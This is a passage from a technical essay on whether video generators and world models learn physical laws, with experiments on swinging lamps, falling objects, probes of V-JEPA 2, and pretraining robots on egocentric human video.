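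Experiments that put pairs of features in conflict showed which kinds of similarity mattered most. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator turned a red square into a ball and a blue ball into a square in all 1,400 tests, so colour took priority over shape. The full order was colour, size, speed, shape, although size and speed hardly conflicted. Colour has no effect on how a ball moves, so a generator that had learned the law would have ignored it. But generators trained on slow red balls and fast blue ones made slow blue balls go much too fast.

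Generators had less trouble with values missing from inside the training range than with values outside it. Those trained only on very slow and very fast balls shifted medium speeds towards slow or fast, but they handled most medium speeds correctly once the gap was narrower. In the collision videos, they did well on pairs of speeds missing from the middle of the training range.

The generator improved the most with scale on new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene in this experiment contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and walls, which gives 70 possible combinations. Human raters checked the generator's videos of ten combinations it had not trained on for physically implausible results.

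| Combinations in training | Share of all 70 | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9% | 67% |
| 30 | 43% | 18% |
| 60 | 86% | 10% |

A smaller generator trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos 24% of the time, so model size helped too. These results are encouraging because robots usually face new combinations. But no robot dataset comes close to covering 86% of the possible combinations, so the first row of the table is closer to a robot's situation.

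Missing information doesn't explain the failures outside the training range. The project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* reports that adding the starting state to the generator's input as numbers slightly increased the error on these cases, and adding it as text increased the error a lot.

### Lamps in an earthquake

In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues reported a much more favourable result from a different experiment in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*. They adapted each of six pretrained video generators on 5,206 rendered videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling shaken by a recorded earthquake. The six included Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Cosmos3-Nano, which had all done badly on FlipTest as released. The researchers used no physics loss, a training term that penalises a model for breaking an equation, so the generators learned only to reproduce the videos.

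In each test, the generator received a first frame and the movement of the ceiling, and had to produce a twelve-second video of the lamp's response. Before the adaptation, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests. Afterwards, Wan2.2 misplaced the lamp by an average of 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel, in 400 new cases.

A model can have a small average error and still violate a physical law, so the researchers tested the pendulum's physics at three levels, each less evident in the training videos than the one before.

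The lowest level is resonance. A lamp on a one-metre rod swings back and forth about once every two seconds. If the ceiling moves much more slowly than that, the lamp moves with it. If the ceiling moves at the lamp's own rhythm, the swings build up, and if it moves much faster, the lamp hardly moves.

Next comes the arc. A rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so it has to rise as it swings out. If the rod has length $D$ and the lamp is a distance $x$ to one side, it rises by

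$$z = D - \sqrt{D^2 - x^2} \approx \frac{x^2}{2D}$$

For a one-metre rod and a swing of 20 centimetres, that is 2 centimetres, or about one pixel.

The hardest level is the longer period of wide swings. Gravity pulls a lamp back a little less strongly than in proportion to its angle, so a wide swing takes longer than a narrow one:

$$T \approx T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16}\right)$$

Here $T_0$ is the period of a very small swing and $\theta$ is the largest angle in radians. A one-metre pendulum takes 2.01 seconds for a small swing and 2.15 seconds when released from 60 degrees. After twelve seconds, the wide swing is about 0.4 cycles behind a prediction that uses the small-swing period.

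| Level | Size of the effect in training, relative to the swing itself | Generators that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Arc of a rigid rod | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Longer period of wide swings | 0.74% | 5 of 6 after two seconds of motion, 1 of 6 from a single picture |

The percentages compare squared distances. To test the last level, Li, Wang and colleagues kept the ceiling still and released the lamp at angles of up to 60 degrees, after showing the generators two seconds of a correct swing. The generators might have just continued the rhythm of that clip, so the researchers replaced it with a false swing that ended in the same position but had the period of a small swing. Most of the lengthening of the period remained, so the generators were not just copying the rhythm.

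### Changing the earthquake halfway

Another test changed only the cause. In 24 new cases, after six seconds, the researchers halved the ceiling's movement, replaced it with a different movement or stopped it, which made 63 edited versions. The first six seconds were identical, so any later difference had to come from the edit. Wan2.2 followed 60 of the 63 edits accurately. Four other generators followed between 53 and 63, and SANA-Video 2.0, the weakest at every stage, followed 27.

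This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and the generators handled it after training only on recordings. The theorem about watching and acting allows for this because the action here, the shaking of the ceiling, doesn't depend on the lamp's weight, so no hidden cause links it to the outcome as one did with the cups. The experiment shows that a generator can learn the effects of an action from video when the action is recorded and doesn't depend on anything out of view, but internet video seldom meets either condition.

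### Beyond the training range, and onto a photograph

The training lamps had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and the researchers also tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. In every test, Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and a generator called Helios gave the shorter lamps a quicker rhythm than any training lamp and the longer lamps a slower one. A generator that copied the nearest example would have reused the rhythm of the shortest or longest training lamp. For Wan2.2, the typical error in the length implied by the rhythm was at most 6.3%.

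That contradicts Kang and colleagues' finding, though the test went only slightly outside the training range. A 1.76-metre lamp swings only 8% more slowly than a 1.51-metre one, whereas the slowest ball in the speed experiment moved at 40% of the lowest training speed. The results with several lamps are more impressive. Every training video had one lamp in the middle of the picture, but when given two or three lamps of different lengths under one ceiling, the best three generators made each one swing at its own rate.

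Wan2.2 also transferred to a photograph of a real lamp. Without further training, it produced swings for six unfamiliar earthquakes, and their timing matched a pendulum between 1.44 and 1.63 metres long. The lamp's proportions in the picture implied a length of 1.41 to 1.57 metres. Nobody shook the real lamp, so the comparison is with the pendulum equation, which is very reliable for a lamp on a rigid rod. The match suggests that the appearance gap mattered little here.

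The study is narrower than its title might suggest, since almost all of it concerns one kind of object, seen from the side against a black background, with motion almost completely determined by the conditions. When the researchers extended it to a block that rocks and hits the floor, as furniture does in an earthquake, the generated block lost only about 31% as much speed at each impact as it should have. The true videos kept the full loss of speed after passing through the generator's compression, so compression did not cause the error. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that an impact is too brief to have much influence on training. This is a serious gap for robots, because grasping and inserting consist largely of brief contacts.

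Most models also had trouble starting from a still picture. When HunyuanVideo-1.5 was given only a picture of a lamp released from 60 degrees, the lamp stayed hanging at an angle. When it was given two seconds of real swinging, the lamp moved correctly. Only Wan2.2 usually got the wide swing right from a single picture, which is all that FlipTest provides. The researchers conclude that "a wrong video need not mean a missing law", because a generator may have learned the law and misjudged the starting state.

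### What pretraining adds

Kang and colleagues' generators had never trained on ordinary video, except for a component that compresses the frames, whereas the lamp generators had trained on a great deal of it. To see how much this mattered, Li, Wang and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the same lamp videos. On ordinary test cases, these models' error was about half of Wan2.2's. They even lengthened the period of wide swings when given two seconds of motion to start from.

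These models did much worse on unusual cases. Their lamps lost their shape when released from a wide angle in a single picture. The lamps' implied lengths went beyond the training range in 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with 36 of 36 for Wan2.2. When a scene had three lamps, the models merged them into one in the middle. A developer who looked only at average error would have picked the wrong model.

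The models trained from scratch were also far smaller in total, since Wan2.2 kept all its original layers and the researchers trained only small additions to them, so the comparison mixes the effects of pretraining and size. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because larger models did no better outside the training range in the ball experiments. More likely, the generators had already learned something about objects and swinging from ordinary video, and learned when to apply it from the rendered clips.

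### Dropping things

*PISA Experiments* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of falling objects, found a similar benefit from pretraining but weaker generalisation to new cases. The researchers filmed 361 real drops, each starting with the object hanging from an invisible wire, and gave the first frame of each to eight video generators, including Sora. In many of the generated videos the object stayed in mid-air, and in some it moved upwards.

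The researchers then trained Open-Sora, an open model and one of the eight generators, on 5,000 simulated videos of falling objects. Its average position error on the real videos fell from 0.175 to 0.076, compared with 0.138 for the best of the other generators. Increasing the training set to 20,000 videos did not reduce the error further, but extra training that rewarded the model for matching the true motion reduced it to 0.067. Training on the same 5,000 videos from random weights, instead of from the pretrained model, gave much worse results.

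The training drops started 0.5 to 1.5 metres up and 1 to 3 metres from the camera. In simulated tests with greater heights or distances, the average error in fall time roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. That is a large error, since a drop from 2.5 metres takes only 0.71 seconds.

Part of the error in fall times may come from misjudging distance rather than from modelling gravity badly. With the camera half a metre above the floor, an object 2.5 metres up and 5 metres away appears at the same height in the frame as one 1.3 metres up and 2 metres away. The first takes 0.71 seconds to land and the second 0.51. If a generator assumes the distance familiar from training and the object is at the other one, its fall time will be wrong by 0.2 seconds even if it models gravity perfectly. Only the object's apparent size, the shadows and the background can indicate the true distance, and apparent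 size may have helped little because the test objects were new.

A single picture of an object about to fall doesn't fix its distance from the camera, so a good world model should produce a range of falling times with the right frequencies. Li, Michel and colleagues generated 128 videos from each of 50 pictures. The individual falls they examined were consistent with a real object at some distance, but the spread of falling times differed detectably from the correct one for all 50 pictures. This matters a lot to a robot that has to decide whether it can catch the object in time, though it hardly matters to a film-maker who needs one believable fall.

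### Rendered video as a supplement

Companies that make video generators use rendered clips more modestly, to fix particular faults. In *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2025) started from a ByteDance generator pretrained on 200 million real videos and added about 51,000 rendered ones. Some showed a camera circling an object, and others people making large movements. Human judges then compared the original generator with the new one.

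| Task | Original generator | With rendered video |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics without deformed limbs | 9% | 61% |
| Dancing without deformed limbs | 30% | 86% |
| Camera circling an object | 20% | 80% |
| Moving subject on a plain background | 26% | 84% |

The tests used only ten prompts per task, but the gains are too large to be due to chance. The camera movement also carried over to food, animals and landscapes, which the rendered set didn't contain.

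These gains depended on the quality of the rendering and 3D models, and on the captions. With low-quality rendering, success on gymnastics fell from 83% to 42%, and with crude 3D models, success on the circling camera fell from 85% to 23%. Captions that marked the rendered clips as rendered raised success on a dance move from 12.5% to 90%. Without them, the generator tended to draw cartoonish people or collapsed bodies. Labels had also helped the pushing robot that Wei and colleagues studied, contrary to what Levine's argument would suggest.

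Adding rendered video helped only up to a point. With half the training clips rendered, success rose to 85%, then fell to 80% with longer training, and the results began to look rendered. *Exploring the Role of Synthetic Data Augmentation in Controllable Human-Centric Video Generation* (2026) later also found that some synthetic clips help, but that too many, or poor ones, bring no further gain.

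Zhao and colleagues say that their generator still lacks an understanding of the underlying physics. Their tests mostly measure shape, such as whether a gymnast's arms stay intact during a backflip. A generated video can pass such tests even if the gymnast lands too late.

### What probes find inside the models

Tests of generated video measure only what a model outputs. Probes, which are formulas like the one Tan and colleagues used for stiffness, estimate what information its internal numbers contain. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) applied probes to every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, a model trained to fill in missing pixels. The probes had to separate possible videos from impossible ones in which, for example, an object vanished or a cube turned into a cone.

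In V-JEPA 2, the accuracy stayed near chance (50%) through the first third of the layers, then jumped to between 85% and 95%. It was highest in the middle layers and declined towards the output. The largest version of VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not reliably. Probes could decode a moving ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the jump onwards.

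V-JEPA 2 spreads a ball's direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, which barely overlap with those that separate possible from impossible events. It doesn't appear to store the direction once and use it for every calculation, as a physics engine would. This may be good enough for prediction, but it gives less reason to expect that what the model learned about motion in one task will carry over to another.

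*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Parast and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results for latent prediction. It compares two versions of V-JEPA with VideoMAEv2 and with VideoPrism, which learns partly by matching videos to text. All four models had the same capacity. The V-JEPA models were better at telling real actions from pretended ones, such as pretending to pick something up. When videos played backwards, their answers were also the most likely to switch to the opposite action, for example from pushing to pulling.

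They then attached the same small predictor to each model, trained it on actions in a robot simulator and used it to plan. With V-JEPA, the simulated robot nearly always opened a drawer or closed a door, while with the others it usually failed. With blurred or partly hidden images, planning succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and 1 with VideoMAEv2. On a task the predictor had not trained on, the V-JEPA models kept about nine tenths of their success rate.

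These are strong results for LeCun's approach, with two reservations. First, the models differed in training data as well as objectives, although an older V-JEPA trained on about a tenth as much video did nearly as well as its successor. Second, opening a drawer in a simulator depends mainly on where things are and which way they move, so it is a weak test of whether a model has learned about friction or force.

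### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can find a quantity that the model never uses. Suppose a network stores a box's overhang $x$ in two internal numbers, $h_1 = 5 + x$ and $h_2 = 5 - x$. A probe can recover the overhang exactly, as $(h_1 - h_2)/2$. But if the layer that draws the next frame uses only $h_1 + h_2$, which is always 10, the network draws the same next frame whether or not the box should fall.

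Something like this may happen in video generators. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes can read from their internal activations whether an event is physically plausible, even when the generated video breaks the relevant law. If the same holds for the position of a box near an edge, that would help explain the failures on FlipTest.

Latent predictive models have a related weakness. Researchers often treat a model's prediction error as a measure of surprise, assuming that impossible events are harder to predict. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested this assumption with rendered videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform, which is possible only over the platform, or fell past it, which is possible only over the gap.

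V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, both over the gap, where stopping was impossible, and on the platform, where it was possible. The error depended on the kind of motion, not on whether anything was there to hold the ball up. A single error cut-off for "impossible" classified 54% of the videos correctly and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones.

On a separate benchmark, Hristov and colleagues' probes distinguished possible from impossible events in V-JEPA 2 with 58% accuracy. This is far below Joseph and colleagues' figure, probably because the scenes were more complex and there were only 57 of them. The experiment shows that the model's error is an unreliable sign of impossibility. It doesn't prove that the model encoded the right answer for the platform videos without using it, because Hristov and colleagues did not run the probes on those videos.

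To show that a model uses a quantity, a researcher has to change it inside the model and see whether the prediction changes. Joseph and colleagues took a step in this direction by suppressing part of the processing in the layers where the jump occurs. Performance on physics and on the order of events dropped sharply, while recognition of still images barely changed, so those layers matter for what the probes measure. It would be more informative to test how such changes affect the future frames a generator produces, or V-JEPA 2's predicted summary.

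### A law that no internet video contains

The lamp experiment does not show whether the generators learned the pendulum's law from 5,206 clips or had already learned most of it from ordinary video. Researchers could test this with an invented law, such as one that makes objects fall with an acceleration proportional to their width. They could train the generators on rendered clips of objects between 5 and 15 centimetres wide, then test them on objects 20, 30 and 60 centimetres wide.

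A generator that learned the rule would make the 60-centimetre object fall with four times the acceleration of the 15-centimetre one. A generator that copied the nearest example would give both the same acceleration, and one that relied on its pretraining would revert to ordinary gravity. The experiment should include a network of the same size with no pretraining, and a parallel set of videos with normal gravity. Reverting to ordinary gravity would be a problem for scientists who hope to discover new laws with such models, but it would suit robot makers, whose robots only need to handle real-world physics.

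Tests on real objects would be more useful for robots. Researchers could fine-tune a pretrained video generator on rendered drops, slides and collisions within a fixed range of values, then test it on footage of real ones with values progressively further outside that range, up to several times the largest training value. They should give the model the first second or two of motion in each clip, so that errors in estimating the starting state aren't mistaken for a failure to learn the law, and they should score impacts separately. If the error grew slowly with distance from the training range and more varied rendered clips kept reducing it, simulated examples would be teaching laws that hold in reality. If the error jumped at the edge of the range whatever clips the researchers added, developers would have to include every condition they care about in the training data.

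## Whether video of people makes robots more capable

Ordinary video doesn't include motor commands, so researchers fill in the missing actions in three ways. They track the person's hands, infer a code for the action from each pair of frames, or have a model predict a video of the task and then work out which movements would produce it. So far, most of the gains have come from combining hand tracking with some robot data.

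### Recovering actions from footage

Hand-tracking software estimates the positions of 21 points on each hand in every frame of a first-person video, along with the movement of the camera. Subtracting the camera's movement leaves the path of the wrist, which a robot arm can copy. Finger movements need another step because a robot hand has different joints from a human one. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to find the joint angles at which a 22-joint robot hand best matches the person's fingers without exceeding the robot's limits.

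The tracked path doesn't include force, so a firm grip and a light one can get the same label. Estimates of the path are also noisy, especially when the held object hides the fingers. When Zheng and colleagues trained on fingertip positions instead of joint angles, small errors in those positions often produced implausible joint angles, and the robot lost its hold on cards and bottles.

Hidden action codes, such as the stand-in actions in CLAP, can be learned without tracking hands. LAPO, an earlier method described in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), finds its codes in much the same way. But the codes have no fixed meaning. One code might stand for "things in the middle of the picture move left", which covers both a hand pushing a cup left and a person turning their head right. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), turning such codes into commands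 a robot can carry out remains an additional challenge. CLAP used robot recordings for this step.

The method that starts from predicted video recovers the actions with an inverse dynamics model, which has to learn from recordings of robots. Some systems, such as DreamZero, predict the video and the actions in one network, which *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) calls joint prediction. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), which introduced DreamZero, describes learning actions this way as a form of inverse dynamics.

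As in Jang's credit card example, the predicted video may show a movement that the robot can't make, and several different actions may lead to the same frames. Small errors in the generated video also cause movement errors. Suppose a gripper 10 centimetres wide is one metre from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, so it appears 60 pixels wide. If it is 57 pixels wide in the generated video, the inverse dynamics model will place it about 5 centimetres too far away, which is enough to miss a cup's handle.

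### How predicted video fails on new tasks

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, measured how much these errors matter. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 9,637 hours of robot data, then kept it fixed. They gave it recorded or generated video of simulated tasks absent from both its training data and the video models', and a simulated robot carried out the actions it inferred. The scores below are success rates on the LIBERO and RoboTwin benchmarks.

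| What the simulated robot carried out | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded actions themselves | 72.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Actions inferred from recorded video | 57.0% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| Actions inferred from video by Cosmos | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Actions inferred from video by Wan2.2 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

Replaying the recorded actions doesn't always work, so the top row is the practical ceiling. The inverse dynamics model came fairly close to that ceiling with real footage, which means the generated video caused most of the failures. Allowing fifty tries per task raised the average success rate to between 4.6% and 6.6%.

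The errors were concentrated in the gripper and the places where it met the object, while the generators used much of their capacity on the background. This fits LeCun's complaint about predicting pixels. To correct the errors, the researchers ran the generated frames through the inverse dynamics model during training and penalised the video model whenever the inferred action was wrong. This raised success from near zero to 47.0%. The correction relied on robot data, because the inverse dynamics model had learned from thousands of hours of it.

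All of these tests took place in simulation. The inverse dynamics model never succeeded when the researchers added noise to the recorded images.

### More hours of tracked hands

Hand tracking doesn't use generated video, and the best evidence for it comes from studies that vary only the amount of footage. In *EgoScale*, Zheng and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, pretrained the same vision-language-action model on five amounts of egocentric video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. They then fine-tuned each version on teleoperated demonstrations, usually 100 per task, of five difficult tasks, including taking a single card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. The average score, which includes credit for partly finished tasks, rose with each increase in footage, from 0.30 to 0.71.

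They also measured how well each version predicted hand movements in videos of people that it had not trained on. The error followed a simple formula:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

$D$ must be in thousands of hours, not hours as Zheng and colleagues define it, because the error would otherwise be negative at 20,000 hours. The error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling removes about 0.002. If that trend continued, the error would reach zero at roughly 3 million hours, so gains must slow well before the 100 million hours that Jang expects developers to use.

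In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, a report from the company GigaAI, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend on real robots. With the robot data fixed, they raised the amount of human video in four equal steps from none to 7,831 hours. Success on four tasks, including dealing cards and picking up eggs, rose at each step. They also removed parts of the pretraining data to see which mattered. Each version of the model made 80 attempts after further training on robot demonstrations of the tasks.

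| Data used in pretraining | Successes out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data, no human video | 40 | 50.0% |
| Robot data and human video without labels | 42 | 52.5% |
| The same, with arm movements labelled | 45 | 56.3% |
| The same, with finger joints labelled as well | 52 | 65.0% |
| All the labelled human video, no real-robot data | 51 | 63.8% |

A difference of two or three successes could easily be due to chance. Even so, most of the gain came from the labels, and the finger labels contributed more than the arm labels.

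### An hour of a person against an hour of a robot

In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same world-action model on either egocentric human video or an equal amount of recordings from many kinds of robots, up to 5,000 hours of each. They then fine-tuned both versions on 15 real-robot tasks and measured how far the predicted actions were from those in held-out robot recordings.

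On the 15 tasks, the two versions had similar errors, 0.0067 after training on human video and 0.0071 after training on robot data. On 25 new tasks, the errors were 0.0204 with human video and 0.0254 with robot data, and increasing the robot data from 100 hours to 5,000 left the error near 0.025. The researchers attribute the advantage of human video to its greater variety and the speed at which people work. In their data, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate movements, compared with 8,000 for the robots.

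Those figures are for predictions, not completed tasks. The abstract also reports 52.5% and 90% higher success on a real robot, but these gains are relative to no pretraining on either human video or robot data, so they don't compare the two sources.

The same group later reported the missing success rates, though only in simulation. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both versions on simulated demonstrations in plain scenes and then changed the surroundings.

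| Pretraining | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of human video | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 52.3% | 27.6% |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 45.6% | 22.4% |

With only 100 hours of each, robot data was slightly better in the changed scenes. The results fit poorly with a simple reading of Levine's view, in which an hour of real robot data should be worth more than an hour of any substitute. However, the test robot was simulated, so data from real robots was a substitute here too.

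*Open-HumanWAM* increased the human video used to train an improved version of its model from 100 to 50,000 hours. The success rate stayed between 87% and 89% in the plain scenes, but rose from 49.1% to 73.2% with new backgrounds and from 21.5% to 42.9% when everything changed. Much of the gain from the extra video was therefore in doing familiar tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.

Pretraining on human video also helped on real robots. With 50 demonstrations per task, a robot without this pretraining succeeded in 57.5% of attempts in familiar conditions, but in 1 of 40 (2.5%) after the researchers changed the tablecloth or the lighting. With pretraining on 50,000 hours of human video, it succeeded in 87.5% of attempts in familiar conditions and 67.5% after the changes.

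### What transfers and what doesn't

None of these scaling results shows which parts of a movement the robot learned from people. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the arm and the fingers separately.

The researchers started with 18,000 hours of raw egocentric video and kept about 1,850 after cutting it into complete actions and discarding clips with poor hand or camera tracking. They pretrained models on 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the remaining footage, plus a fixed set of about 270 hours of recordings from a real two-handed robot and 80 hours from simulated kitchens. They trained every model for the same number of updates, with three quarters of the examples drawn from the human video, so the smaller sets of footage were repeated more often.

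The team did this for both a vision-language-action model and a world-action model. Both predicted the position and rotation of each wrist and fingertip over the next 32 steps. The fingertip positions were relative to the wrist, so a misplaced arm didn't also count as misplaced fingers.

| Going from 1% to 100% of the human video | Vision-language-action model | World-action model |
|---|---|---|
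| Wrist position error, real robot recordings | down 20.2% | down 18.8% |
| Wrist position error, simulated kitchen recordings | down 14.6% | down 9.6% |
| Wrist rotation and fingertip errors | no steady fall | no steady fall |
| Success in the simulated kitchen | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

These are modest gains for 100 times as much human data. The errors are averages of squared distances, so a 20% fall means the typical wrist was only about 11% closer to the right place. The success rates come from 240 attempts per model, so each gain is 13 or 14 extra successes. Either gain alone could be chance, but chance is less likely because both models improved by about the same amount.

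Yuan and colleagues suggest that errors in the tracked hand positions hide small finger movements but matter less for wrist movements of 30 centimetres. Human and robot hands also need different adjustments to keep hold of the same object. If Yuan and colleagues are right, more footage of the same quality would keep improving a robot's reach but do little for its grip. Brooks would expect roughly this from training without touch.

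The *GigaWorld* results seem to conflict with this, because finger labels gave that robot its largest gain. But *GigaWorld* used joint angles as labels, while *EgoStudy* used fingertip positions, which did worse than joint angles in *EgoScale*. *EgoStudy* also stopped at 1,850 hours of footage, near the bottom of the range in *EgoScale*. Better labels or much more footage might therefore still reduce finger errors, but *EgoStudy* is the only one of these studies that tracked those errors separately as the footage grew.

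*EgoStudy* also provides some evidence against Levine's prediction that larger models will learn less from substitutes because they can tell the sources apart, though the networks it compared differed in size by less than a factor of three. Doubling the size of the vision-language-action model's pretrained network did not reduce what it gained from human video. The model's representations of human and robot images also moved closer together as the amount of human data grew. Among the world-action models, the one with the larger video network gained clearly, while a smaller one did not.

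Results were worse with uncut recordings than with clips of complete actions, and worse with two-word captions than with detailed ones. Models that used a single source of human video had wrist errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as models that used a mixture, but Yuan and colleagues note that the robot data also differed between those conditions.

### Footage without action labels

All the large gains so far come from filtered footage labelled with hand movements. *Open-HumanWAM* tested the effect of the labels by pretraining on the same 1,000 hours of video with and without them. Against new backgrounds in simulation, the policy succeeded 13.0% of the time without hand labels and 34.8% of the time when about half of the footage had them. Longer training improved the model with labels and left the other almost unchanged.

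Software can estimate hand positions from video after it is recorded, so the labels don't require special recording equipment. About 40,700 of the 50,000 hours in *Open-HumanWAM* are internet videos labelled this way. But these videos are all first-person, and the team kept less than half of the internet footage it started with.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) gives the best case for unlabelled footage at a modest scale. Its model trained on robot data while learning to predict a summary of a future frame from first-person video. With raw clips from the Ego4D dataset, it did worse than a model trained on robot data alone. It did better only after the researchers discarded clips with an unstable picture or no visible hands, which left about a quarter of the footage. With another dataset, adding up to 1,500 hours of video steadily raised success in altered simulated scenes but made no difference in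 familiar ones. Predicting summaries gave a success rate of 76.2%, compared with 60.0% for predicting the compressed pixels that video generators use. On a real robot, the policy succeeded about as often as π0.5, in 20 of 50 attempts compared with 22, despite training on less robot data.

V-JEPA 2 comes closest to learning from raw internet video. In 2025, Meta pretrained it on more than a million hours of this video without action labels, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms and their movements. To plan, the robot compared the predicted result of each possible movement with a picture of the goal. It could pick up and place objects in two laboratories that were not in the recordings. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to see and predict from ordinary video and learn about actions from very little robot data. But picking and placing depends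 mostly on where things are, which is also what transferred best in *EgoStudy*.

Dyna Robotics, which makes the largest claim for human video, says it pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of egocentric video, and it credits "pure video instead of scarce action data". According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, Dyna trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours. After further training on robot data, they scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% respectively on 14 tasks. Only the million-hour version could turn a key in a lockbox, succeeding 90% of the time.

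If unlabelled video did cause Dyna's improvement, that conflicts with the experiments in which such video added little. But those experiments used 1,000 to 8,000 hours of video, and most of Dyna's improvement came after 10,000 hours, so unlabelled video may help only in very large amounts. Dyna also ran the tests itself, and a jump from 0% to 90% on a single task is weak evidence of a general trend.

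### How robot data adds to human video

*EgoStudy* cites a 2025 finding by Kareer and colleagues, including Levine, that robots learn more from human video if they have first trained on varied robot data. This supports Levine's claim to Patel that large models trained on real data get better at using other kinds of data.

*EgoScale* shows that a model trained on a lot of human video may need little robot data. Before the final fine-tuning, Zheng and colleagues also trained the model on about 50 hours of video of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints. The robot then learned two new tasks from one robot demonstration of each object and 100 human demonstrations. It scored 0.88 out of 1 for folding a shirt and 0.55 for unscrewing bottle caps. Versions trained without the large-scale human video, or without the matched data, failed.

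The 4 hours of robot data covered 344 tasks, some of which involved folding, so folding a shirt was less new to the robot than the single demonstration suggests. Four hours is still very little robot data for such complicated hands.

In *Open-HumanWAM*, human video improved a model already pretrained on 14,600 hours of robot data. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised the average success rate on 20 real tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, with no fine-tuning in either case. This is a useful gain, but the robot still failed more than two thirds of the time, so it still needs training on each task.

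Simulation can also supply some of the robot actions that human video lacks. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, collected 500 simulated recordings and 500 human demonstrations for each of four two-armed tasks. The simulation provided movements that the robot could make, and the human footage showed what real rooms look like. A policy pretrained on both and fine-tuned on 80 real-robot recordings per task succeeded in 62.5% of attempts in new scenes, against 8.8% for one trained on the real recordings alone. With equal data-collection time, pretraining on both sources did 35 percentage points better than pretraining on either alone.

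### Varying human and robot data together

Most of these studies hold the robot data fixed while adding human video, so they can't show how much of one can replace the other. A better experiment could vary both, training one model design on every combination of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of human video with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours of robot data. Researchers would prepare the same footage in three ways: with no labels, with wrist labels only, and with wrist and finger labels. In a further version, people wearing force-measuring gloves would record a small share of the footage.

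People outside the developing company should run the tests, on real robots and on tasks that appear in none of the training data. Half the tasks should need only accurate placement, such as putting a cup on a shelf, and half should depend on contact, such as picking up an egg or loosening a tight lid. The testers would need about 1,500 attempts per version to reliably detect a rise in success rate from 40% to 45%. That is six times as many as in *EgoStudy*, so they would probably have to start with the extreme combinations.

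Jang's view would gain strong support if, as more human video was added, the versions with 10 hours of robot data caught up with those that had 10,000. If they improved but levelled off at a lower performance, human video would be a supplement to robot data, as Levine argues. Brooks would be right about dexterity if performance on the contact tasks barely improved however much labelled video was added, but did improve once the force recordings were included.

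## Whether a learned simulator can stand in for the real world

As well as training a policy directly on recordings of a robot and its commands, a developer can train a world model on them and let policies practise inside it. The world model replaces a physics engine, and nobody has to write its rules by hand. This is attractive for towels, ropes and liquids, which physics engines simulate poorly. Levine points out, though, that such a model contains only what it learned from its recordings.

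### How a learned simulator runs

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built a learned simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. One network compresses each camera image into a small summary. A second network predicts the next summary from the last few summaries and the robot's commands, and a decoder turns that prediction into an image. A policy takes the image as input and outputs a command, the simulator generates the next image, and the cycle repeats.

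This model keeps only its recent summaries of the scene, whereas a physics engine keeps an explicit record. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors carry over. If the model makes a rolling ball 2% faster than it should be at every step, relative to the previous frame, the ball's speed after 20 steps is $1.02^{20} \approx 1.49$ times the correct one.

Real rollouts can do better or worse than this, depending on what happens to an error once it exists. Let $e_n$ be the error after $n$ steps, and suppose each step adds a new error of 2% and multiplies the old one by $g$:

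$$e_{n+1} = g\,e_n + 0.02$$

| Factor $g$ | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.02 (the rolling ball) | 49% |
| 1.2 | 373% |

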